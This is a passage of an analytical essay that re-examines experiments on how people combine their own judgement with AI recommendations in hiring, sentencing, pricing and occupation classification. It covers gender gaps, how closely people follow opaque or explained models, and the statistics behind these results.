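| Surgeon | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.62 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Professor | 0.42 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.57 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Teacher | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The bag-of-words predictions are mostly close to the observed gaps. The neural-network predictions are too large for paralegals and teachers, the two tasks where unaided people had the largest gaps. For paralegals, an even blend with any weight must fall between the unaided 0.09 and the network's 0.11, but the observed gap was 0.03. For teachers, the observed gap was also below both the unaided 0.10 and the network's 0.03, though only 0.01 below the network's.

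When a person and a model both favour the same gender, a joint gender gap smaller than either of theirs must come from chance or from the person giving the model's advice more weight for one gender than the other. For paralegal jobs, unaided people selected about 64.5% of the qualified women and 55.5% of the qualified men. The network selected 92.5% and 81.5%, and people using it selected 69.5% and 66.5%. Selection rates therefore moved 18% of the way towards the network's for women and 42% of the way for men, which is how uneven the weights would have to be if chance played no part. People who noticed that they were favouring women might well accept the network's advice more readily when it recommended a man they had passed over. But the same pattern could arise if the network happened to recommend men with more convincing biographies.

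The difference between 0.10 and 0.03 amounts to a small number of people, about 13 fewer women and 13 more men selected out of 800 qualified candidates.

### How far chance could move the gaps

Every gap compares 400 qualified women with 400 qualified men. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/400 + *p*(1 − *p*)/400]

where *p* is the TPR. At a TPR of 0.60 this is about 0.035. A difference between two groups' gaps has a standard error of nearly 0.05, because both gaps are uncertain. By the usual standard, a difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

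None of the changes from people alone to people with the neural network reaches that level. The largest is for teachers, where the gap fell by 0.08, or 1.6 standard errors. For paralegals it fell by 0.06, or 1.3 standard errors. Peng and colleagues found significant gaps for these two occupations when people worked alone, but not when they worked with the neural network. However, gaps of 0.09 and 0.03 can easily differ by chance.

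The two aided teams differ more clearly from each other, by 0.12 for paralegals (2.6 standard errors) and 0.13 for surgeons (2.9 standard errors). Testing six tasks makes it more likely that at least one difference arises by chance, and a simple correction for this raises the significance threshold to about 2.6 standard errors. The surgeon result exceeds that threshold, but the paralegal result is so close that rounding in the published figures could put it on either side.

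Even so, blending predicts much of this difference. The bag-of-words model was more biased than the network on both tasks and people gave it more weight, so its team should have had the larger gap even if nobody reflected. Subtracting the predicted difference leaves 0.05 for paralegals and 0.07 for surgeons, or about 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors. The difference between the teams' biases is the experiment's strongest statistical result, but it therefore gives little support to the idea that the network made people correct their own biases.

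The combined results from all six tasks are also consistent with an even blend plus ordinary sampling error, for both teams. The test divides each departure from a team's predicted results by its standard error, squares these values and adds them up. If chance were the only cause, the total would average about 6. It is 5.7 for the neural-network team and 3.4 for the bag-of-words team.

The random recommendations narrowed people's gap by about 0.07 for teachers and widened it by about the same amount for surgeons. These shifts were as large as the paralegal departure that looks striking with the network.

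Regression to the mean may also make the improvement look larger than it was. Paralegals and teachers stand out because their unaided gaps were the largest of the six, and the largest of several noisy measurements is usually somewhat too large. A second group of people would tend to show smaller gaps on those tasks with or without a model.

These tests assume that the judgements were independent, but they were not. Participants had to pick exactly four people, so choosing a woman left one fewer place for everyone else. For someone choosing at random, this rule makes the standard error about 7% larger. If some participants completed several slates, the true uncertainty would be even larger. But Microsoft's released data make it possible to compare the groups slate by slate, which would remove some of the noise.

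There may still be a real effect even though the experiment can't rule out chance. An experiment of this design would need roughly 750 slates per task, instead of 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting a departure of 0.06 from the blend.

### When accuracy and fairness rise together

The results could suggest that a team has to give up accuracy to become less biased. The formula implies no such rule. Take a person with a TPR of 0.60 and a gender gap of 0.10, and give her four models that all have a TPR of 0.85 but differ in their own gaps. The hybrid gaps would be:

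| Model's gap | Weight 0.3 (hybrid TPR 0.68) | Weight 0.6 (hybrid TPR 0.75) | Weight 1 (TPR 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises with the weight in every row, because the model is better at the task than the person. With a model less biased than she is, her gap shrinks at the same time. With a more biased model, each gain in accuracy comes with a larger gap. If the two have opposite biases, the gap shrinks to zero and then grows in the other direction. The turning point is

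*w* = human gap / (human gap − model gap)

which is 0.5 in the last row. A model that is fairer but less accurate than the person would reverse the problem, since relying on it more would reduce both her bias and her accuracy.

The hiring experiment contains several of these cases. When people followed the bag-of-words model more closely on the surgeon slates, they were more accurate but also more biased. On the teacher slates, the same readable model made people much more accurate, and their gap either shrank or did not change.

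Blending predicts that people would have been about as fair if they had relied more on the neural network. With the weights they gave it, the predicted gender gaps average 0.05 in size, ignoring which gender they favour. If they had given it the weights they gave the bag-of-words model, the predicted gaps would still average 0.05, and the TPR would rise from 0.66 to 0.73. By this calculation, an employer with these two models would do best to use the network and persuade people to follow it more.

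In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, the bias display improved both task performance and fairness. This was easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because the researchers copied each criminal history across ethnic groups and sexes. No group was therefore more likely to reoffend than another, and treating the groups alike did not reduce accuracy.

### How a fair model can widen a gap

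Giving the model the same weight for every group limits how much bias it can add, because the hybrid gap always stays between the person's gap and the model's. If people follow the model more for one group than for another, the hybrid gap can fall outside that range. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) worked out which models can never make a person's decisions less fair, however selectively she follows them.

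Suppose a recruiter working alone selects 60% of qualified women and 70% of qualified men. Two models are both perfectly fair by themselves. One selects 80% of the qualified candidates of each gender and the other selects 65%. Her gap depends on when she follows them:

| She follows the model for | Gap with the 80% model | Gap with the 65% model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Women only | 0.10 | −0.05 |
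| Men only | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

If she takes the 80% model's advice only about men, she doubles her gap, even though the model treats women and men identically. The 65% model cannot make her less fair. Its rate lies between her rates for women and men, so any advice she takes from it either raises her rate for women or lowers her rate for men.

Real candidates also differ in education, experience and so on, and a person might follow the model for some kinds of candidate and not others. Ge and colleagues call each combination of such features a *type*. They prove that a model is safe under every pattern of compliance if and only if it meets three conditions. With women as the group the person treats worse, these are:

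- The model's own gap is no larger than the person's.
- For every type, the model gives women at least as high a chance of selection as the person does.
- For every type, the model gives men no higher a chance of selection than the person does.

The conditions are sufficient because following such a model can only raise the women's rate and lower the men's. This could put men at a disadvantage, but never by more than following the model completely would, and the first condition keeps that within the size of the original gap. The conditions are necessary because a person could become more biased if any of them failed. For example, if the model rated women with foreign degrees lower than the recruiter did, she could widen her gap by following it only for them. The theorem also covers people who take a weighted average of their own judgement and the model's, even if the weights vary by type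 and gender.

The third condition limits how a model can improve accuracy. A model violates it by identifying good male candidates the recruiter would have missed, even though this makes her more accurate. Safe models can improve accuracy only by correcting her when she underrates women or overrates men. Ge and colleagues show that in some settings no model can be safe under every pattern of compliance, fair by itself, and at least as accurate as the person. For example, suppose a person already makes the most accurate decisions possible but has a gender gap. Any model without a gap must then either be less accurate than she is or be one that could make her less fair if she follows only some of its advice.

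Neither trained model in the hiring experiment would pass this test. On the surgeon slates, the neural network selected about 86% of the female surgeons and 93% of the male ones, while unaided people selected 58% and 64%. If people had followed the network for men and ignored it for women, their gap would have been about −0.35. If they had followed it only for women, the gap would have been about 0.22 in women's favour. Because people had to pick exactly four candidates, they might not have been able to reach these extremes. Still, the network's accuracy and its own small gap could not have guaranteed the observed gap of −0.03.

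Ge and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice using records from Virginia, which in July 2002 introduced a tool to help judges identify people with felony convictions who were unlikely to reoffend and could be kept out of prison. They estimated how each of 170 judges sentenced without the tool and when each judge followed its advice, then simulated the judges' decisions with other tools. With the most accurate tool, 54% of judges became less fair to Black or White defendants than without a tool. With the most accurate of the tools that were fair on their own, fairness and accuracy both improved on average, but 14% of judges became less fair and 27% less accurate. With a tool built to meet the three conditions, only two judges became less fair, and by a negligible amount.

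The simulation assumes that judges would have followed each imaginary tool in the same pattern as the real one. The researchers found the kind of selective compliance that the theorem guards against. The judges whose fairness declined most were more likely to accept a recommendation more lenient than their own view if the defendant was White.

### When selective use is worth the risk

Selective use can also improve accuracy. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that a person who gives a model the same weight in every kind of case can never be more accurate than both the model and herself alone, because an average of two accuracy levels can't exceed the higher one. To beat both, she has to rely more on the model where it is stronger and more on herself where she is. The hiring experiment fits this result. People weighted the models evenly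 across cases, and both teams were more accurate than people alone but much less accurate than the models.

Donahue and colleagues show that a team more accurate overall than both the person and the model must give up some fairness, because it must do worse than the unaided person on at least one kind of case. They assume that the team's error rate on each kind of case lies between the person's and the model's. If the team did better than the person on every kind, the model would have to be better than the person on every kind too, and the team could not be more accurate than the model alone.

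The cases that get worse may or may not belong to one gender or ethnic group. In one numerical example, the team's average error is 0.40, below the model's 0.44 and the person's 0.68. But the gap between the kinds of case the team handles best and worst is 0.84, slightly more than the model's 0.83 or the person's 0.80. The hiring teams never faced this trade-off, because they were so much less accurate than the models that they could improve for women and men at the same time.

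A model can also fail to reduce bias because it judges candidates the same way the person does. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studied algorithms that must shortlist equal numbers of women and men from a mostly male pool. Such an algorithm has to go further down its ranking of women than of men. If the hiring manager uses the same criteria as the algorithm, she will find the shortlisted women weaker on average and hire fewer of them, even if she has no gender bias. If her criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, the women's lower algorithm scores don't affect her choices, and she hires women and men equally often.

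Simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms showed the same pattern. Balanced shortlists did least to raise the share of women hired when the algorithm and manager agreed most. This measure differs from the TPR gap, but the result also means that two equally fair models can lead the same person to different outcomes.

People may also learn from a model about candidates in general while learning nothing about the group they misjudge. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* considers someone who believes that two groups differ by an amount *δ* when the true difference is a smaller amount *Δ*. If the model makes separate predictions for each group, the person's final estimates differ on average by

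(1 − *w*) × *δ* + *w* × *Δ*

where *w* rises with the amount of data behind the predictions and with how unsure the person was to begin with. This is the blending formula again, except that the weight now follows from how a rational person would update her beliefs. But if the model ignores group membership and gives one prediction for everyone, the expected difference in her estimates stays at *δ*. The prediction tells her how good candidates are on average and nothing about how the groups compare. She can give the model a great deal of weight and become more accurate without becoming any less biased.

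Preliminary results from an accompanying experiment with 1,241 participants are consistent with this. Participants guessed how well other people had done on a maths test, and for each test-taker they saw the average score of similar people. When those averages combined women and men, participants guessed that women had done worse overall, even though women had done better. When the averages were specific to each gender, the gap between guesses for women and men almost disappeared.

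The likely cause was a misunderstanding of how education relates to scores for each gender, which is less blatant than a belief that women are bad at maths. Participants rated women and men of the same age and education about equally, even with the combined averages. Thinking harder about one's own prejudice would not necessarily correct this misunderstanding.

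## Whether people follow an opaque model less and work harder

The first two steps of the self-reflection hypothesis are that people rely less on a model they can't follow and then examine the case more closely. Neither step involves bias, so researchers can test both on tasks that don't involve comparing women with men, such as stocking shops or pricing apartments. In the hiring experiment, people conformed less to the neural network than to the bag-of-words model, but in other studies people have followed opaque models at least as closely as readable ones.

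### Stock allocators who argued with the readable model

DeStefano and colleagues ran their field experiment at Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. According to Brown, Tapestry's allocators received recommendations from the readable sales average for half of their decisions and from the opaque machine-learning model for the other half. Both algorithms recommended quantities that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, so accepting a recommendation meant changing that judgement.

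The two algorithms performed about equally well, but when allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque one's recommendations more often and got better results with it. Brown reports that overruling the readable one led shops to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and earn less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten allocators, two managers and two developers) to find out why. Their main explanation is "overconfident troubleshooting". When a recommendation based on the sales average surprised allocators, they tried to work out where the number had come from, and often invented a reason why it was wrong. For example, an allocator might trace a large order to one busy week, decide that the week was a fluke, and cut the order. Allocators couldn't trace the machine-learning model's recommendations in this way, so they had fewer grounds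 for changing them.

This is the opposite of the first step of the hypothesis, and it also fits poorly with the second. The allocators put their extra effort into the model they could read, and they used it to find fault with the algorithm, whereas the hypothesis needs people to find fault with themselves. If opacity made anyone at Tapestry doubt their own judgement, they responded by deferring to the model, which would reduce bias only where the model was less biased than they were.

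The second explanation is that allocators knew their colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. Brown quotes the researchers, who credit the combination of peer involvement and a model nobody could inspect. The ten allocators interviewed at one company can describe how they came to reject a recommendation, but their interviews can't show how much each cause contributed. Separating the two causes would take four groups, one with and one without peer involvement for each algorithm.

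The forecasting experiment by Lehmann and colleagues suggests that peer endorsement is not the full explanation. No colleagues had vouched for any algorithm in that experiment, yet people gave less weight to a forecast when they learned that it was a simple average. Tapestry's allocators may likewise have thought that three weeks of sales were too crude a basis for a decision. That three-week average did ignore promotions and holidays, but the allocators' corrections still made things worse.

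Readable information had the opposite effect at Zara, another fashion company. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how closely Zara's managers followed a software tool's price recommendations over seven sales campaigns. According to IESE Business School's summary, Zara started giving managers feedback on their actual revenue and made that feedback easier to interpret. The managers who had overridden the tool most then followed it more.

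Zara made the results of the managers' own decisions clearer, which had little to do with the tool's calculations. This is closer to self-reflection than anything that happened at Tapestry, and it didn't require an opaque model. The Zara managers were also more likely to deviate from the tool when they had too many recommendations to check. Overriding the tool can therefore be a way to save effort, so following it less often doesn't prove that people thought harder.

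### Apartment prices with the formula hidden

Tapestry's two algorithms differed in data and reputation as well as readability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed those differences in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Their pricing model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for all but one apartment, the same predicted price.

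The 1,250 participants in the first experiment, including a group with no model, practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each guess, and then priced twelve more. For each of these twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better, but they didn't follow it any more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-input formula.

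The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's estimates lay from the model's, so they could have missed a smaller one. Participants who saw the two-input formula reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't act on that confidence, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

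People who saw all eight coefficients followed the model less on ordinary apartments than the other groups did, and they made larger pricing errors. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, but it appeared in both experiments. This result is the reverse of what the self-reflection hypothesis predicts. It probably happened because eight coefficients are a lot to take in.

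The third experiment used a better measure of influence. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers could then calculate

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is like the weight on the model in the hiring experiment, but it is calculated from each person's answers before and after seeing the prediction instead of from a comparison between groups. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one.

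People corrected the model's price for the odd three-bathroom apartment more when they couldn't see the formula. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for the three, so anyone who read the formula could have seen why the price was wrong.

This finding partly favours opacity. People who couldn't see the formula relied on the ordinary predictions about as much as everyone else but moved further away from a bad one, as they should if they were overriding the model selectively. But nothing suggests that they had become suspicious of the model or of themselves. They probably noticed the bathrooms because they had fewer numbers on the screen, which would explain why a note about the layout almost removed the difference. People who saw the formula were also better at correcting mistakes in the third experiment, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment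 before seeing the model's prediction. Neither the note nor looking at the apartments first involves hiding information from people.

The evidence for this benefit is also narrow, because it comes mainly from one apartment that the researchers invented. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people's price estimates were from the model's in either of the first two experiments, although people who saw it made larger pricing errors.

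I would expect an uncluttered screen to do less for gender bias.

A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms looks wrong, but a female surgeon's biography looks ordinary even when a model has underrated her. The bias shows up only across many candidates, and a reviewer sees them a few at a time.

### Reasons that make advice more persuasive

Most explanations in practice cover a single recommendation. A lender might see that a model marked an applicant down for a short credit history, for example, without seeing the whole formula. Such explanations tend to make people follow the model more. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite several experiments in which people accepted more wrong predictions when they saw which features the predictions were based on. In the 2026 used-car experiment by Mishra and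 colleagues, the most informative display increased acceptance of both wrong and correct advice. The first step of the hypothesis therefore holds for this kind of opacity, since people relied on the model less without the explanation, but they also rejected more of its correct advice.

Chen and colleagues also asked 26 participants to think aloud while predicting people's incomes and classifying biographies with help from an AI. The AI explained its predictions in two ways. One scored how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and the other showed two similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the right answer for each. The feature scores led people to accept wrong predictions and didn't improve their decisions compared with having no AI. With the similar cases, people accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone. Most participants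 had plenty of experience with machine learning, and 26 is a small number, so the recordings of their reasoning are more useful than the performance results.

In those recordings, people overrode the AI when they already had a strong view of the right answer, when they saw that it had relied on a feature they thought was a poor guide, or when they knew of some limitation that made its prediction doubtful. The similar cases interfered less with people's own thinking, and they could also show that the AI had been wrong about someone much like the person in question.

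Reviewers who see no explanation can still override a model because they have a strong view or distrust AI. But they can't see whether it relied on a bad feature, which is how they would catch a model that marked someone down for the word "she". Their strong view may also come from a stereotype. Removing explanations could therefore make reviewers rely more on their own judgement without giving them any reason to question it.

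*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the answer could have revealed that race or gender played a part. These participants seem to have found it convenient not to have an explanation, whereas according to the self-reflection hypothesis, a missing explanation bothers people and makes them think.

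### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

None of these experiments shows that opacity makes people work harder. The closest evidence that a recommender can change effort comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. He asked them to judge only maths ability, and built the applications from an international survey of adult skills whose maths test gave him a right answer for every candidate. Recruiters clicked buttons to open each part of an application, so he could record their clicks as well as their time.

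One group worked without AI. The other groups each had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or always. Dell'Acqua told each of these groups how accurate its AI was, and let everyone practise on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

He expected the better AI to make people lazier, and set out the reasoning in a small formal model. A recruiter sees a score *s* between 0 and 1 from the AI. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

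*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) × *p* / [*s*^(*a*−1) × *p* + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)]

where *a* measures the AI's precision, and an AI with *a* = 1 is useless. The recruiter can either go by the score or pay a cost *C* in effort to study the application, which always reveals the right answer. Studying is worthwhile only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

Suppose that half the candidates are good, the cost is 0.15 and the score is 0.8. With *a* = 2, the candidate is good with probability 0.80, so the recruiter studies the application and gets it right. With the better AI, *a* = 3, the probability is 0.94, so she trusts the score and decides less accurately, making the wrong choice 6% of the time.

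Dell'Acqua also proves that, in this model, people who underrate the AI make better decisions because they study more applications. This is probably the best theoretical case for opacity. If hiding the AI's reasoning lowers people's opinion of the AI, they should work harder and make better decisions.

The proof depends on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua points out that this rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, but those cases are common. Without AI, his recruiters were right 72% of the time, and people in the hiring experiment were right 58% of the time. Someone who is less accurate than the AI even with their best effort loses accuracy by doubting its recommendation.

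The table gives the main results, with the figures for the AI groups calculated by adding his estimated effects to the no-AI average:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
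| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, a clear difference. They didn't click significantly more, so they seem to have spent about 50% longer on roughly the same information. They may have been weighing their own view against the AI's, or just hesitating. The extra time shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the task to 8 in the second.

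Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" doesn't describe the other groups very well. Recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort than those with no AI. The formal model can't explain this, because in it nobody has more reason to study an application than someone without AI. Perhaps recruiters need time to decide what to do when they disagree with an AI they know to be unreliable.

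The evidence for a benefit to accuracy is weaker than the evidence for an effect on time. The two imperfect AIs led to nearly the same share of correct decisions (*p* = 0.5). The weaker AI's advantage approaches significance only on the ten-point score, which also rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, though the difference was not significant. Ethan Mollick, in a popular account that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, wrongly wrote that their decisions were worse.

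Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI did worse because they followed it too much. But if they had followed it every time, they would have been right on 85% of applications instead of 74%. His statistical test assumes that the quality of the AI affects accuracy only through how often people follow it, but a better AI also gives better advice.

Following the AI more selectively could have helped the recruiters. The algebra from the hiring experiment gives a rough idea of how selective each group was. Recruiters with the 85% AI accepted about 78% of its correct recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. For the 75% AI, the published averages imply that recruiters accepted 69% of the correct recommendations and only 5% of the wrong ones.

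That last figure is hard to believe. If it is right, doubt led these recruiters to catch 19 out of 20 errors in half a minute per application, while recruiters without AI got more than a quarter of all applications wrong. They would also have agreed with the AI less often than if they had ignored it, since two independent judges with these accuracy levels would agree about 61% of the time. The recruiters' individual decisions would show whether they caught that many errors or whether one of the averages is wrong.

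Even a solid result here would show an effect of the AI's quality, not its opacity, because no group saw how its AI worked. The groups differed only in how good the AI was and what they had heard about it. Opacity could produce the same extra effort if people took it as a sign of poor quality. The stock allocators evidently didn't take it that way. People in the hiring experiment might have, since they followed the neural network about as often as they followed random picks, but they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

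### What could change the direction

Hiding how an algorithm works doesn't reliably make people follow it less, and at Tapestry they followed the opaque algorithm more. Withholding the reasons for a particular recommendation more often reduces reliance. People in Dell'Acqua's experiment worked harder because they knew the AI was often wrong, and an employer can tell people that about any model, interpretable or not.

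Expertise probably makes people more willing to rely on their own judgment. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare staff in which less experienced caseworkers stuck more closely to an algorithm's risk scores, while senior ones investigated further themselves. Dell'Acqua likewise attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. It raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, though given the standard errors, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Independence also means people gain less from a good model. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others 17. The Tapestry allocators also knew their work well, and they used that knowledge to overrule a sound model.

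What people hear about a model also affects how much they follow it. Participants in the hiring experiment knew only that the recommendations came from an AI. A stated accuracy or a colleague's endorsement might have made them follow the neural network more, though not necessarily every time. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that its AI was right more than 99% of the time, and they still contradicted it on 15% of applications.

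The effect of uncertainty may depend on whether people know that others like them have tested the model. DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators accepted the opaque model more when they felt very unsure, and they suggest that unsure people look to others with similar experience. The participants in the hiring experiment had good reason to feel unsure, because they did little better than chance on their own. But nobody they knew had tested the neural network, and they largely ignored it.

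## Predicting occupations with and without highlighted words

In the hiring experiment, people using the neural network saw different recommendations from people using the bag-of-words model, and that alone could have made their gender gaps differ. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used the same kind of biographies but avoided this problem. They gave everyone identical recommendations and varied only what they showed people about the reasons for each recommendation.

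### Fourteen biographies and two word lists

Schoeffer and colleagues recruited 600 people without special expertise through Prolific, a website for online studies, and randomly divided them into three equal groups. Each person read 14 biographies, one at a time, and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and earned a £0.05 bonus per correct answer.

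One group saw no explanation, another saw highlights on job-related words such as "research" and "students", and the third saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "she" and "husband". The colour of a highlight showed which occupation the word pointed to, and a stronger shade meant the word mattered more.

The highlights came from two real models, each a weighted list of words. One could use only 543 task-relevant words, which appear more often in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation. The other could use only 214 words that strongly predict gender, including "dance" and "engineering" as well as pronouns. Since neither model was a black box, the experiment tests what happens when people don't see an explanation. It doesn't test models that can't be explained.

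Two such models often make different predictions, so the researchers kept only biographies for which both predicted the same occupation with similar confidence. They also dropped those where either model's confidence was above 80%, because these might be too easy. This left 690 of 16,221 biographies, from which they picked the final 14 by hand.

For 12 of the 14 biographies, the AI's recommendation matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. It was right about three male professors and three female teachers, and wrong about three female professors and three male teachers. The other two biographies were of a female professor and a male teacher whom the models classified correctly. Participants saw both among their first five biographies, so that they wouldn't conclude that the AI always classified men as professors.

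The published percentages add up only if they leave out those two and cover the other twelve. On these the AI was right exactly half the time, which turns out to be useful. Someone who overrides such an AI more often, but at random, fixes as many mistakes as she makes. Her accuracy can rise only if she overrides wrong recommendations more often than right ones:

accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of wrong recommendations overridden − share of right recommendations overridden)

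Accuracy here therefore directly measures how well people chose when to follow the AI.

### More overriding, no better judgement

The gender gaps in this table are calculated from the error rates for professors. The four middle rows show how often people overrode each kind of recommendation.

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
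| All recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Female professor, AI says teacher (wrong) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Male teacher, AI says professor (wrong) | 41.1% | 33.0% | 39.6% |
| Female teacher, AI says teacher (right) | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Male professor, AI says professor (right) | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gender gap among professors | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

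Neither kind of highlight improved accuracy. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). With about 200 people in each group, the highlights are unlikely to have improved accuracy on these biographies by more than about one percentage point.

People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were task-relevant. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, attributes this to suspicion of gender bias and notes that the extra overrides were no more accurate. Of the 4.5 points, 2.7 were corrections and 1.8 were new mistakes, so about 60% of the extra overrides were right, almost the same as the 59% for all overrides in the task-relevant group. People shown gendered highlights overrode the AI only about three points more often than people who saw no explanation, and that difference could be chance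 (*p* = 0.08).

The gender gap among professors was about half as large with gendered highlights as with no explanation. With the highlights, people recognised more of the female professors (63%, compared with 59% without) and fewer of the male ones (73%, compared with 78%). Neither change is significant alone, but a rough calculation from their *p*-values suggests the gap shrank by about 2.5 standard errors, so the reduction is probably real. Among teachers, the gap favoured women and hardly changed, from 19 percentage points to 16.

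Schoeffer and colleagues also conclude that task-relevant highlights made people reinforce stereotypes, but the evidence for this is weaker. With those highlights, people called 75% of the men professors, up from 69%, and 53% of the women, up from 49%. The difference between the sexes grew from 19 points to 22, an increase small enough to be chance. Perhaps highlighting the word "research" made both men and women look more like professors.

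Participants in every group overrode the AI most often when it had called a female professor a teacher. But they also overrode about 40% or more of the correct recommendations for female teachers, and they rejected "teacher" for correctly classified men more often than "professor" for correctly classified women. Schoeffer and colleagues infer that participants liked to promote people to the higher-status job. If the experiment had included only female professors misclassified as teachers, this habit would have looked like people reflecting on gender and correcting a bias against women.

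### From perceived fairness to overriding

Schoeffer and colleagues propose that highlighted words affect people's decisions by changing how fair they think the AI is. In their account, people who think the AI is unfair override it more often, and if its recommendations follow gender stereotypes, the overrides go against those stereotypes. The gender gap then shrinks, whether or not the overrides are correct.

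The first link is well supported. After the task, participants rated whether the AI's procedures were free of bias, whether they met ethical standards, and whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was a point lower with gendered highlights, and since participants were assigned to groups at random, the highlights must have caused the difference.

People rated the AI as much fairer when the highlighted words were about the job, even though both groups saw the same recommendations, with the same mistakes about the same female professors. They were judging the AI by the words it used rather than by how it treated women and men. That can mislead them, because a model can disadvantage women without using any obviously gendered word, as De-Arteaga's earlier work on these biographies found. A company could also exploit the effect by showing respectable-looking reasons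 for a biased recommendation, so that reviewers override it less.

The link between perceived fairness and overriding is only a correlation. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest had overridden 31%. If the relationship is linear, each one-point drop in perceived fairness goes with about five percentage points more overriding, close to the 4.5-point difference between the two groups. But participants rated the AI after they had finished, and someone might have called it unfair because they had rejected half its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues had a good reason for this order, since asking about fairness first could have changed how people decided.

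Participants who gave the model low ratings corrected more of its mistakes but also introduced more new ones, in about equal measure. Their suspicion made them override the model more often but did not help them choose which predictions to override.

### How a gap can shrink without better judgement

Suppose there are 100 candidates of each kind, and the AI classifies every man as a professor and every woman as a teacher. A reviewer overrides it at random, first 20% of the time and then 40%. The table shows how many candidates she classifies correctly.

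| Candidates | AI's recommendation | Correct with 20% overriding | Correct with 40% overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 female professors | Teacher (wrong) | 20 | 40 |
| 100 male professors | Professor (right) | 80 | 60 |
| 100 female teachers | Teacher (right) | 80 | 60 |
| 100 male teachers | Professor (wrong) | 20 | 40 |
| All 400 | | 200 | 200 |
| Gender gap among professors | | −0.60 | −0.20 |

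She is right about 200 people both times, but two-thirds of the gap has gone. Twenty more female professors get the right label, and twenty male professors lose theirs. If *r* is the share she overrides, the gap is

gap = *r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1

and it disappears when she overrides half the recommendations, which is the same as tossing a coin for each candidate.

If the model were right 85% of the time, the same 20-point increase in overrides would lower accuracy by 14 points. If that model also favoured men, the extra overrides would make the reviewer less biased and less accurate without any reflection.

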